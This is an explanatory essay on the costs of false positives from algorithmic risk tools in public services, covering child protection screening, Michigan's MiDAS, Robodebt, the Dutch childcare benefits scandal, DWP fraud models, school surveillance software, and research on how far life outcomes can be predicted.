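Child protection teams may have had a better chance than the judges of improving on their tools' predictions. Their tools exclude the current allegation, which is often the most important fact in the case, so staff have a large advantage over the tool. A bail algorithm may already include much of what the judge knows. The teams also have to agree with one another, which may prevent some exceptions made for bad reasons. The studies also measure success differently. If a judge releases a mother so that she can look after her children and she later misses court, the release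 counts as an error, even though it may have been a defensible choice.

Experience may not teach reviewers which details matter, because many never find out whether they were right. The AFST's screeners do not normally learn what happened to a family after they referred or dismissed a report, so they could give weight to an irrelevant detail for years.

### Pressure to go along with a flag

Even reviewers who have the right facts may defer to the tool. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when pilots stop checking for faults that their instruments fail to report. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong flag despite evidence against it, as when a doctor orders an invasive test because software flagged a disease that the patient's other results make unlikely.

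Research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues links automation bias to time pressure and complicated tasks, both common in child protection. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, teams had about 15 minutes for each report. People are less prone to the bias if they expect to answer for their decisions. Some people make the opposite mistake and stop using a system after seeing it fail, which researchers call algorithm aversion. The Douglas County caseworkers looked at the scores as instructed and then usually did what they had already decided to do, which is neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion.

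A reviewer can also see that a flag is wrong and still have good reason to follow it. If a screener dismisses a flagged report and the child later dies, the file will show that she ignored a warning. An unnecessary investigation mostly burdens the family, and her managers are unlikely to ask why she ordered it. One team in Douglas County decided not to investigate but worried that a supervisor would overrule them "because of the score".

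Agency rules can add to this pressure. In Allegheny County, staff need a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report with the high-risk label, but not to investigate one that the tool recommends dismissing. This makes it easier to correct a false negative than a false positive. Staff have shown the same tendency. Both of the Douglas County teams that changed their minds switched to investigating, and the screeners in the glitch study were better at correcting scores that were too low. Training can also discourage dissent, as it did when Dutch probation officers heard that their own judgment was no better than a coin toss.

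But a low score can also protect staff by giving them a reason not to investigate a family. That may be why teams in the western county investigated fewer low-risk families when they could see the scores, and why unnecessary investigations of lower-scoring families fell in Allegheny County.

Haim and Vaithianathan write that a tool may have little effect if staff can freely ignore it, so an agency that wants it to have real influence may need a rule behind it. They suggest that the agency could investigate every high-scoring report unless the team gives reasons for an exception. Written reasons leave a record that the agency can later check against what happened. But they take a few minutes to write, which makes every exception more work than compliance, and this matters most to a team with three other reports to discuss in the same hour.

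### The cancelled gun alert

Human review can fail even when the reviewers get the answer right. On 20 October 2025, software that searches security camera footage for guns raised an alert about a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, who was sitting outside after football practice. The software had apparently misidentified the student's empty crisp packet as a weapon.

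The school system's security staff checked the alert within minutes, saw no gun and cancelled it. But the principal had also received the alert and did not realise that they had cancelled it. She reported it to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. Officers handcuffed and searched the student, who said they arrived with guns drawn. They found no weapon.

Omnilert, the company that supplies the software, said afterwards that the process had worked as intended because its role was to pass a possible threat to people who could verify it. The company was right in that narrow sense. But when security staff withdrew the alert from the system, that did not stop everyone who had already seen it from acting on it. A tally of false alarms caught by human reviewers would include this one, even though the police still handcuffed the student.

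## What false positives cost people and agencies

The Baltimore County gun alert ended in handcuffs because the police acted on it. A wrong flag from a message-sorting tool at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does almost no harm. People on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, send their case managers about two million online messages a month, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025). The tool uses the words in a message to predict whether somebody may be at risk of harm, and DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes it as a way to help staff respond to urgent messages sooner. If it wrongly flagged 1% of all messages, staff would open about 20,000 a month earlier than necessary. The senders would lose nothing, though other claimants might wait a little longer for a reply.

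The same 20,000 errors would do far more harm if each one stopped a payment. An unnecessary phone call takes a few minutes and an inspection may require days of finding documents, but a stopped payment can make someone miss rent. Someone who is arrested can lose their job even if prosecutors later drop the charges. A child wrongly placed in foster care can spend months away from their family, and the agency cannot undo that separation.

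One flag can also lead to several of these in turn. Suppose a benefits review takes an honest claimant two hours, which she values at £20, and that one in ten also misses the deadline for sending documents and loses a month's payment of £800. Most false positives cost the claimant £20, but the average is £100. An agency that considered only the typical £20 cost would set its threshold for flagging people far too low.

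### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to detect unemployment benefit fraud. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the whole process could run without human involvement. The software found a discrepancy in a claimant's records, flagged it, sent a questionnaire, decided whether the claimant had committed fraud, and began collecting the money. It decided using logic trees, which are fixed sequences of questions that lead to an answer.

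The main indicator was a mismatch between the claimant's reports and other records, such as an employer's. One cause of false positives was "income spreading", according to midpage's case summary, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). Employers reported wages by the quarter, without showing when in the quarter they were earned, and the software divided them evenly among the weeks. Suppose a woman earns $5,200 in January, loses her job and truthfully reports no income in February and March. The software spreads her wages over 13 weeks, at $400 a week, so she appears to have hidden $400 in every week she claimed benefits.

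The questionnaire did not explain why the software had flagged the claimant, so she had little chance to explain her circumstances. The software recorded fraud if she chose certain multiple-choice answers or did not reply, even if she had never seen the questionnaire.

The penalty was four times the amount in dispute, so a claimant accused of taking $1,000 owed $5,000 including repayment. According to testimony to the Maryland General Assembly, this was the highest penalty in the country. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

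The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 after staff told its director that the system was finding fraud too often. A lawyer at the agency had earlier advised against the logic trees for fraud, but nobody acted on his advice, according to the federal court opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (FindLaw). When the US Department of Labor objected in September 2015 that an automated system may not decide that someone committed fraud, the director replied that she could find no such limit in the regulations.

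MiDAS's best-known figure is a 93% error rate, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) took from the state's first check. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts behind it. The state had reviewed 22,427 of 53,633 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, so the positive predictive value among the reviewed cases was 7%.

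A fuller review in 2017 covered 62,784 cases and 49,910 people. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the software had made alone, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). It reversed about 44,000 cases in total, so roughly 10,000 of the 22,600 cases involving staff were reversed, or about 44%. Staff therefore made false accusations much less often than the software, although they may have had clearer cases, and 44% is still far too high for accusations of fraud. Some people whose fraud findings were reversed may still have been overpaid by mistake.

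Michigan Public (2017) reported that the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who lost homes to foreclosure, had cars repossessed or went bankrupt.

The agency refunded $20.8 million after the 2017 review. A $20 million settlement for the wider damage received final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,000 people share it, a small fraction of those the system accused. The claimants' lawyer told Bridge Michigan that all of them would recover more than they had lost (*Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*). In a federal case against the agency's supervisors, an appeals court let the claim of unfair procedure proceed in 2019, but ruled in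 2023 that the evidence did not show a violation of any clearly established law (Justia, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023).

### Proving innocence

The 2017 review covered only people who had not appealed, and about 70% of the fraud findings against them were wrong. A low appeal rate therefore does not show that an agency's flags are accurate.

Some of these people probably never learned of the accusation in time. Others may have decided that fighting it would cost too much. Michigan Public (2015) reported that one claimant, Patterson, hired a lawyer with $2,000 he had set aside for his taxes, and that a judge found no evidence of fraud. Suppose an innocent person faces a false debt of $1,500, and a $2,000 lawyer gives her a 90% chance of clearing her name. Appealing would save her $1,350 on average but cost $2,000, so she would lose less money by paying the false debt. If she doesn't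 have $2,000, she can't hire the lawyer anyway.

Innocence also gets harder to prove with time. Michigan ran MiDAS on claims going back another six years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*. Few people could show what they had earned in a particular week of 2008, and their employers might have closed in the recession.

False positives do more harm when other offices copy the finding and treat it as settled. The court opinion on FindLaw describes this happening in Michigan. The collections unit did not decide whether claims were fraudulent, and its manager said she had no power to stop collection. Staff told callers who disputed a finding to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its helplines. When a claimant went bankrupt, another unit sent the file to the attorney general's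 office, which could ask the court not to cancel the debt. That unit had no procedure for checking whether the fraud finding was right.

Each of these offices could do its own job correctly and still add to the harm from the original mistake. Reversing the finding does not automatically undo its consequences. Carr reports that some claimants were still failing credit checks in 2024, nine years after the agency switched off the automatic decisions.

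### Robodebt

Australia used similar arithmetic on a national scale in Robodebt, a scheme for recovering welfare payments that began in the mid-2010s. The scheme compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but if the records disagreed and the person did not produce payslips or other proof, the software divided the annual income evenly among the fortnights and calculated a debt.

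A hypothetical benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Tom earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. He then loses his job and claims the full benefit for 13 fortnights.

| Per fortnight | While working | While claiming |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$500 |
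| Benefit due on actual income | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | Not claimed | A$50 |

Tom was paid correctly, but the software calculates that he was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and owes A$5,850. The calculation is right for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but wrong for casual and seasonal workers and anyone who loses a job, who are the people most likely to need the benefit.

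A mismatch between the records could still be a sensible reason to look at a case. Before Robodebt, staff often asked employers when they had paid the wages. The scheme moved that work to claimants, some of whom had to find payslips from years before.

In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaged income alone. When the court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. Some of the people with unlawful debts probably did owe something, but nobody can say how many, because the agency never established what most of them had earned in each fortnight.

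Debt collectors pursued some claimants, and the government took tax refunds from others. A royal commission, an Australian public inquiry with strong legal powers, heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after receiving debt notices. In its 2023 report, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism".

In 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million, the figure AI as Normal Technology gives for the money the government took. It also cancelled unpaid debts, and the 2021 settlement added A$112 million. After the royal commission published evidence of what officials knew, the claimants' lawyers reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

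### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance in advance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a machine-learned model to score applications by their risk of being incorrect, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

AI as Normal Technology lists dual nationality among the model's inputs, but according to the Dutch data protection authority, the input was whether an applicant was Dutch. The tax authority also kept records of dual nationality that it should have deleted, and officials used nationality when they looked for organised fraud. The data protection authority found all three practices unlawful. A Dutch and a non-Dutch parent who had filled in the same form could therefore have different chances of being checked.

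The model did not distinguish honest mistakes from fraud. A parent might have lost a receipt, misunderstood a form or relied on a childcare agency that did the paperwork badly. At the time, officials and courts also applied the law without taking honest mistakes into account. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and those who could not prove they had paid their full share could lose the entire allowance.

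Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the allowance covers €10,000, and a mother pays €1,500 of her €2,000 share. Together with the allowance, she has paid €11,500, or 95.8% of the bill. A proportional rule would reduce her allowance to €9,583 and leave her owing €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would have owed the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court abandoned that rule only in October 2019.

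AI as Normal Technology reports demands for hundreds of thousands of euros. If officials decided that a parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they refused the usual instalment plan. The tax authority kept a separate blacklist of more than 270,000 people it suspected of fraud, many of whom did not know the list existed. Staff used it in decisions about other benefits and taxes.

Statistics Netherlands later counted more than 1,600 children of affected parents who had been taken into care between 2015 and 2021. This count does not show that the debts caused the removals, since money troubles, family problems and official attention tend to occur together. When the statisticians compared affected families with similar unaffected ones, they did not find that the scandal had made child protection measures more common. The comparison measured an average effect, so the debts could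 still have led to some of the removals.

The cabinet resigned in January 2021. The state offered each affected parent at least €30,000 and cancelled many of their debts. Early accounts counted around 26,000 to 30,000 wrongly accused parents, but by 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 as victims, and many were still waiting for it to assess their full losses. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data and €3.7 million for the blacklist. AI as Normal Technology links the larger fine to the risk model.

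### How much of the harm came from prediction

Only the Dutch case involved a model that estimated risk from past cases, and the model was just one of several ways parents there came under suspicion. Officials also investigated everyone who used certain childcare agencies.

| | How people came under suspicion | Rule that produced the debt | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Mismatched records | Wages spread over a quarter; silence counted as fraud | Fourfold penalty, seized wages and refunds |
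| Robodebt | Mismatched records | Annual income averaged over fortnights | Claimant had to disprove the debt |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Risk model, tip-offs and group investigations | One unpaid share could cost the whole allowance | Full repayment, often without instalments |

A more accurate model would have done little for Tom, because his debt came from dividing one number by another, not from a prediction. It would not have helped the Dutch mother either. Her application did contain an error, so a flag on it was a true positive, and the rule then turned €417 into €10,000. AI as Normal Technology puts too much of the blame on prediction when it says that the Dutch authorities used the algorithm to wrongly accuse 30,000 parents.

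But the model's predictions determined who was exposed to the rule that parents must repay the full amount for small mistakes. If a model flags foreign parents twice as often as Dutch parents for review under that rule, foreign parents will be ruined twice as often, even if both groups make the same mistakes. With a milder rule, the same biased model would still have been discriminatory, but it would have caused unequal paperwork and some small bills, and few people would have lost their homes.

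### British benefit reviews

DWP has used algorithms to select housing benefit claims for checking. In a pilot, two-thirds of the high-risk claims involved the wrong payment. After three years of full use, the share was one in three, according to *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) by Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group. The group obtained the figures from the department and calculated that about 200,000 people had been reviewed although their payments were correct. These checks cost the government about £4.4 million, or £22 each, which doesn't include the time claimants spent finding documents or worrying.

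Universal Credit has a much larger programme called Targeted Case Review. An agent asks a claimant for evidence, checks it and interviews the claimant by phone. The claimant has two weeks to send the evidence, and DWP may suspend their payment if they miss the deadline. DWP selects most of the claims using simple rules that analysts derive from data, and picks others at random.

*Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, compared with the 24% that the Department for Work and Pensions had expected. Staff reviewed 924,000 claims that year, so they must have found nothing wrong in about 740,000. Not all of these were false positives, because some had been chosen for review at random.

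The hit rate was also lower than the 24% that DWP found when it checked random claims for its annual statistics. But the annual check counts any error of 10p or more, while the reviews look for larger ones, so the lower rate doesn't show that targeting does worse than random selection. DWP says that targeting finds more errors than not targeting, by about 12 percentage points.

DWP uses a machine-learned model to look for fraud when new claimants request an advance because they need money before their first payment. The model flags high-risk requests for a member of staff, who decides whether to pay. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official record from December 2025, describes the model as around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than random selection. That does not show how many flags are wrong, which also depends on how common fraud is. If 2% of randomly selected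 requests were fraudulent and the rate among flagged requests were three times as high, 6% of flags would be correct and 94% would be false positives. If 20% of randomly selected requests were fraudulent, 40% of flags would be false positives.

Legitimate requests that the model flags are paid a median of one day later than requests approved automatically. The delay is short for most claimants, but some could wait much longer. If 90 people waited one extra day and 10 waited 60, the median would still be one day. The National Audit Office also reports that the model flagged older claimants and people who were not British nationals more often than the fraud found among them justified. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into the concerns about nationality and closed the matter without further action in August 2026, according to its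 *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

DWP may soon use machine learning to select people for the much larger review programme too. In December 2024 a minister said that DWP did not use "algorithm driven risk scoring" to choose those cases, as Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024) records. On 19 November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to choose them, with staff making all the decisions.

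On 9 October, a member of parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, how many of the referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. DWP gave no numbers in its answer of 22 October, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). It said that it does not use AI or machine learning to "refer claims directly for fraud investigation".

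Both statements can be true. A review checks whether a payment is correct, and an agent refers the claim to fraud investigators only if something looks suspicious. The advances model likewise refers requests to a caseworker. But the words "directly" and "fraud investigation" exclude the flags that most claimants would notice, because having to send documents within two weeks to be paid is a burden whatever the department calls the check.

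### Software that reads pupils' messages

Many American schools pay for software that scans what pupils write on school accounts for signs of violence, self-harm or bullying. The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that one such product, Gaggle, had sent the schools in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms set off by homework.

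A word such as "kill" or "suicide" means something different in an essay about a novel than in a message to a friend, but the software often failed to distinguish between these contexts. In one photography class, it wrongly flagged pupils' pictures as nudity and deleted them from their accounts. Only pupils who had kept copies could show that their pictures were harmless. The others, like Michigan claimants without payslips, lacked the evidence to contest the software's decision.

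These false alarms usually led to a conversation with an adult, but the consequences were much worse for a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee. Her classmates had been teasing her about her tan and calling her Mexican, and she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans, which set off an alert. The police arrested her the same morning, and her mother says they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest and a psychological evaluation.

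The software identified the girl's words correctly but missed the conversation around them. An adult still had good reason to speak to her, but the arrest also depended on a state law that requires schools to report threats of mass violence to the police. Much of the harm therefore came from enforcement, as it did in the Netherlands. Gaggle's chief executive told the Associated Press that the school had not used the product as intended, which is to let adults step in before the police need to.

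In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 cases in which pupils were taken for a psychiatric examination without their consent. Some of those pupils may have been in real danger, and the alert may have been the most useful thing the school did for them. But the same alert did serious harm to a frightened child who was not in danger.

### Staff time and ignored alerts

False positives also take up staff time. DWP spent about £358 million on its Universal Credit reviews from 2022–23 to 2024–25, or £311 for each of the 1.15 million claims. About 21% were incorrect, so finding one incorrect claim cost nearly £1,500. DWP estimates that the reviews saved £581 million, which is still more than they cost. In 2024–25 each agent finished just over one review a day. If correct claims took as long to review as incorrect ones, reviewing correct claims took about 690,000 working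 days that year.

False positives also cause agencies with a fixed number of staff to miss real cases. An investigator who spends the morning with a wrongly flagged family cannot visit another family in that time. If most alerts are false, staff may also stop reading them carefully, a problem called alert fatigue.

False alarms may lead people to dismiss useful warnings too, a problem researchers have studied longest in hospitals. In 2006 Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. Many of those decisions were sensible, since a doctor may know that a patient has taken two drugs together for years without trouble. In a 2017 study by Jessica Ancker and colleagues, doctors became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received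 during a patient's visit, and also less likely when more of the reminders were repeats.

Alarm fatigue can be fatal. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 serious events involving alarms on medical equipment between 2009 and mid-2012, and 80 of the patients died. A common factor was that staff had stopped responding to constant alarms. Most of those alarms came from monitors and other devices, so the figures do not measure the harm from risk scores. But nurses have to divide their limited attention between device alarms and risk-score alerts, and 88% of the alerts from Epic's first sepsis model were wrong.

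A lower threshold can lead to more missed cases because of alert fatigue. Suppose a school's software sends 100 alerts a month, 30 of them about pupils in real trouble, and staff follow up 90% of the alerts properly, so they help 27 pupils. The school then lowers the threshold, and the software sends 400 alerts, 45 of them real, which means its sensitivity has risen by half. If staff can properly follow up only half of the alerts, they help about 22 pupils, five fewer than before.

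### Counts that agencies seldom publish

Most of the figures in these cases became public because someone outside the agency pressed for them. Michigan reviewed its cases after lawsuits, press coverage and federal intervention. Big Brother Watch obtained the housing benefit results from DWP, and reporters obtained the count from the Kansas schools. The National Audit Office, which audits DWP, published the hit rate for Universal Credit reviews.

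In its record of the advances model, DWP withholds most technical details and how often the model is used. It argues that openness could help fraudsters get round its controls. That may justify withholding the indicators, as with the Border Patrol's driving indicators, but not the results. DWP should be able to count the honest people its model flags, since staff decide every flagged request and also check a random control group.

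Parliament's Public Accounts Committee has pressed the department on this. Its chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, said departments need to be "upfront and transparent" about machine learning if they want the public's trust (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

Even a department that published everything would still have to define a false positive. Michigan's reviewers counted a case as wrong if they found no fraud, but DWP counts a review as a success if the payment was incorrect for any reason, including an honest mistake. DWP would therefore count a claim with a £5 error as a success, while Michigan's reviewers would probably have counted it as a false positive.

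### The victims of missed cases

When an agency reacts to a scandal by raising its threshold for flagging fraud, other people bear some of the losses. Michigan's unemployment agency falsely accused tens of thousands of people, then paid billions of dollars to real fraudsters during the pandemic. Bridge Michigan also reports that an audit found $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes. The earlier scandal may not explain these losses, since the pandemic brought an unprecedented number of claims, but they show that fraud continues after an agency switches off a bad detector.

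DWP defends its advances model in a published fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, by arguing that doing nothing would let people steal public money, while demanding evidence from everyone would slow down every honest claimant. Before the model, all new claimants had to attend an appointment in person before they could get an advance. A person without money for food might prefer a small chance of a one-day delay to a compulsory appointment. This is a good argument for a light check before a payment, but a much weaker one for penalties and seized wages, which Michigan could have postponed until a person had looked at the case.

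Missed errors can also harm claimants. If DWP overpays someone by £50 a month because of an honest mistake and nobody notices for three years, she owes £1,800 that she has already spent. An early review would have stopped the debt at £50 or £100. Other reviews find that a claimant has been receiving too little.

In child protection, both false positives and missed cases can do lasting damage. Kelly Capatosto, a researcher on race and public policy, wrote in The Imprint, a child welfare news site, that headlines about neglected or dead children push agencies to treat a missed case as the greater danger. She pointed out that foster care is traumatic for a child who was safe at home, and that children can also be abused or die in foster care. A screener who sends an investigator to a home where a child is safe usually does far less harm than one who ignores a child in danger. But if the investigation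 ends in an unnecessary removal, the false positive also harms a child.

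## How far individual outcomes can be predicted

Agencies often respond to complaints about false positives by promising a better model or more data. Whether either would help depends on why the current predictions fail. A better model can find patterns that a weaker one missed, but only if those patterns are in the records. Some outcomes also depend on events that happen after the agency makes its prediction.

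### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 2017 researchers led by a team at Princeton University ran a competition to find out how well anyone could predict the lives of American teenagers. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. The data came from the Fragile Families study, which follows children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers had questioned parents, teachers and the children, and visited their homes, at intervals from birth to age nine. Contestants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families.

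For half of the families, they also received six outcomes from when the child was 15: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether the household had faced eviction, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the main carer had taken part in job training. They had to predict these outcomes for the other families, and 160 teams submitted valid predictions.

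The organisers scored the models by R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from predicting the average for every family. A score of 0 means the model does no better than predicting the average, and 1 means its predictions are perfect. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

When predictions of a yes-or-no outcome are well calibrated, R² is the gap between the average predicted risk for people who experienced the event and the average for people who did not. About 6% of the families in the training data had faced eviction, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy*. At that rate, an R² of 0.05 would mean an average predicted risk of 10.7% for evicted families and 5.7% for the others.

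A benchmark model with four variables predicted almost as well as the winning models and better than many teams' models. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, plus a measure of the same outcome, or a similar one, at age nine. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the true outcomes, and nearly all the teams predicted poorly for the same families. This suggests that the choice of method was not the main obstacle.

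Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the six outcomes were an unlucky selection. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, they predicted 484 outcomes at age 15 from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the selected model did no better than predicting the average. They also compared the models with a regression on the single most strongly related variable, an even simpler benchmark than the earlier one. The median gain over it was 0.01.

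Some outcomes were much easier to predict, including whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). These tend to change slowly or follow a regular course. A regression using only the child's sex and height percentile at age nine predicted height as well as the best of the thousands of models. The results are provisional, because Cantrell and colleagues have so far used only half of the sample, and they did not test the newest methods. They also predicted outcomes six years ahead, while many social services predict only weeks or months ahead.

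### Why the predictions failed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the winning model's prediction. They also divided the expected squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f̂(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f̂(X) − E[Y | X])²]

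Here Y is the outcome, X is everything on record about a person, and f̂(X) is the model's prediction. The first term on the right, which they call irreducible error, arises because people with identical records still have different outcomes. The second, learning error, arises because the model's prediction differs from the true average outcome for people with those records. A better algorithm or more training cases can reduce only learning error. The name "irreducible" is slightly misleading, because recording another relevant fact about each person reduces the first term.

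Suppose the true rate of missed hearings among defendants with Dana's three answers is 33%. The irreducible error for this group is 0.33 × 0.67, or 0.22. If the formula wrongly put the rate at 40%, the learning error would be 0.07², or 0.005, so correcting it would remove only about 2% of the total error. Asking why they missed the earlier date would reduce the error more. If half had a good reason and a 13% risk, and the other half had no good reason and a 53% risk, the irreducible error would still fall only from 0.22 to 0.18.

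In the interviews, some unexpected outcomes came from events after the last survey at age nine. One girl eventually dropped out of school after her father died and her mother became depressed. A boy called Charles was predicted to have a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75, for a term when he attended online school from the basement and often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs.

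Other surprises came from facts that the surveys could have recorded but either missed or recorded too crudely. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning during a chaotic period at home. Hennessey said at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. Her mother sometimes threw her out of the house, but children whose relationship with their mother was only cool were recorded the same way. Hennessey's average was 1.25, compared with a prediction of 2.71.

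Lola and Hennessey are examples of missing context, but the interviews did not reveal a short list of extra questions that would have helped with most families. Another child had a landlord who built him a home gym. Few families have such a landlord, so it would be hard for a model to learn what difference one makes. 12,942 yes-or-no facts already allow 2 to the power of 12,942 possible records, and the contestants had 2,121 training cases. Recording more facts can therefore reduce irreducible error while increasing learning error.

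The interviews cannot show how much each part contributes to the total error. It is also easy to explain a life in hindsight. A parent's death can seem to explain why a child left school, even though many children who lose a parent stay in school. Lundberg and colleagues reduced one source of bias by not telling the main interviewers the children's grades or the model's predictions.

### National registers and language models

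National registers can help test whether individual outcomes are hard to predict mainly because there are too few cases. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch competition in which 147 researchers predicted who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One set of models used government records on all of the country's nearly six million residents aged 18 to 45, and trained on four million of them. Another used a detailed survey, with known outcomes for only 1,382 people.

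The competition scored models by F1, a kind of average of the share of people with a new child whom the model identified and the share of its positive predictions that were right. The score is high only when both shares are high.

| Model | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| A few demographic facts | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Stated intention to have children | Not recorded | 0.64 |
| Transformer trained on life events | 0.57 | Not entered |
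| Fine-tuned language model | 0.57 | Not entered |
| Best entry (combined decision trees) | 0.59 | 0.76 |

*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) applied a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to Danish registers. Each person's health and socioeconomic records were arranged in chronological order so that the model could learn from the sequence. Contestants adapted this approach to the Dutch data, but it did not beat the older tree-based method.

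The best register model identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of its positive predictions were right. This is far better than guessing, since only 15% of the population had a child. The threefold gain over a simple model based on basic demographics is partly due to different thresholds. The simple model predicted a birth only when the probability exceeded 50%, while several teams chose their thresholds to maximise F1.

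The two columns are not directly comparable because births were more common in the survey sample. But when Sivak and colleagues ran both winning models on the same people, the survey model made smaller errors. The other model's four million training cases did not make up for the lack of a question about people's plans. Courts could not easily improve their predictions by asking defendants about their plans, because a defendant who intends to skip a hearing is unlikely to say so.

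Training on more people would not help much either, since gains were marginal beyond about 100,000 cases. Sivak and colleagues also estimated the highest achievable score by simulating chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception. Even a model given everyone's age, partnership and firm intentions would score between 0.88 and 0.96 on the register population. Better information or methods could therefore raise the score considerably from 0.59, but chance would still keep it below 1.

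The competition closed in October 2024, so its language model is now old. Most panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly over many years, are too small to train a transformer from scratch. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) have since tried to overcome this in *LifeSentence* by taking a pretrained language model with 24 billion parameters and training it further on life events written out as text. Comparisons between language models and other methods have had mixed results, depending heavily on the outcome being predicted and the baseline.

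*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) tested four models, all since superseded, on the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries. They were less accurate than ordinary regression, and their errors were largest for the least satisfied people, whom a welfare service would most want to find. *Large language models predict cognition and education* found that models given essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. The models may have done well because essays contain information that a table of indicators leaves out. A newer model may make better use of a register, but it cannot use information that the register lacks, such as a plan that nobody recorded or a death that has not happened yet.

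### Equally accurate models that disagree

Suppose Dana's court could use a second formula that is wrong about exactly as many defendants as the first, but puts less weight on age and more on pending charges. It gives Dana a risk of 22%, below the threshold. Whether the court flags her depends on which formula it uses, and the court can't choose between them on accuracy. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

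How often two models disagree about a person depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Two models that are each wrong about 30% of people will never disagree if they are wrong about the same people, but will disagree about 60% of people if their errors never overlap.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured the disagreement between models using data from RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to inform decisions such as parole. RisCanvi combines 43 indicators in a logistic regression and rates each prisoner as low, medium or high risk. Singh and Castillo built 78 alternative models of similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 releases from 2019. In 29% of these cases, the person returned to prison for a new crime within five years.

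On average, two models picked at random agreed on 91% of the cases. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of them, although their weights varied a great deal. For the remaining 30% or so, the choice of model could change the prediction, and two random models disagreed roughly three times in ten. The disagreements were concentrated among people close to the threshold.
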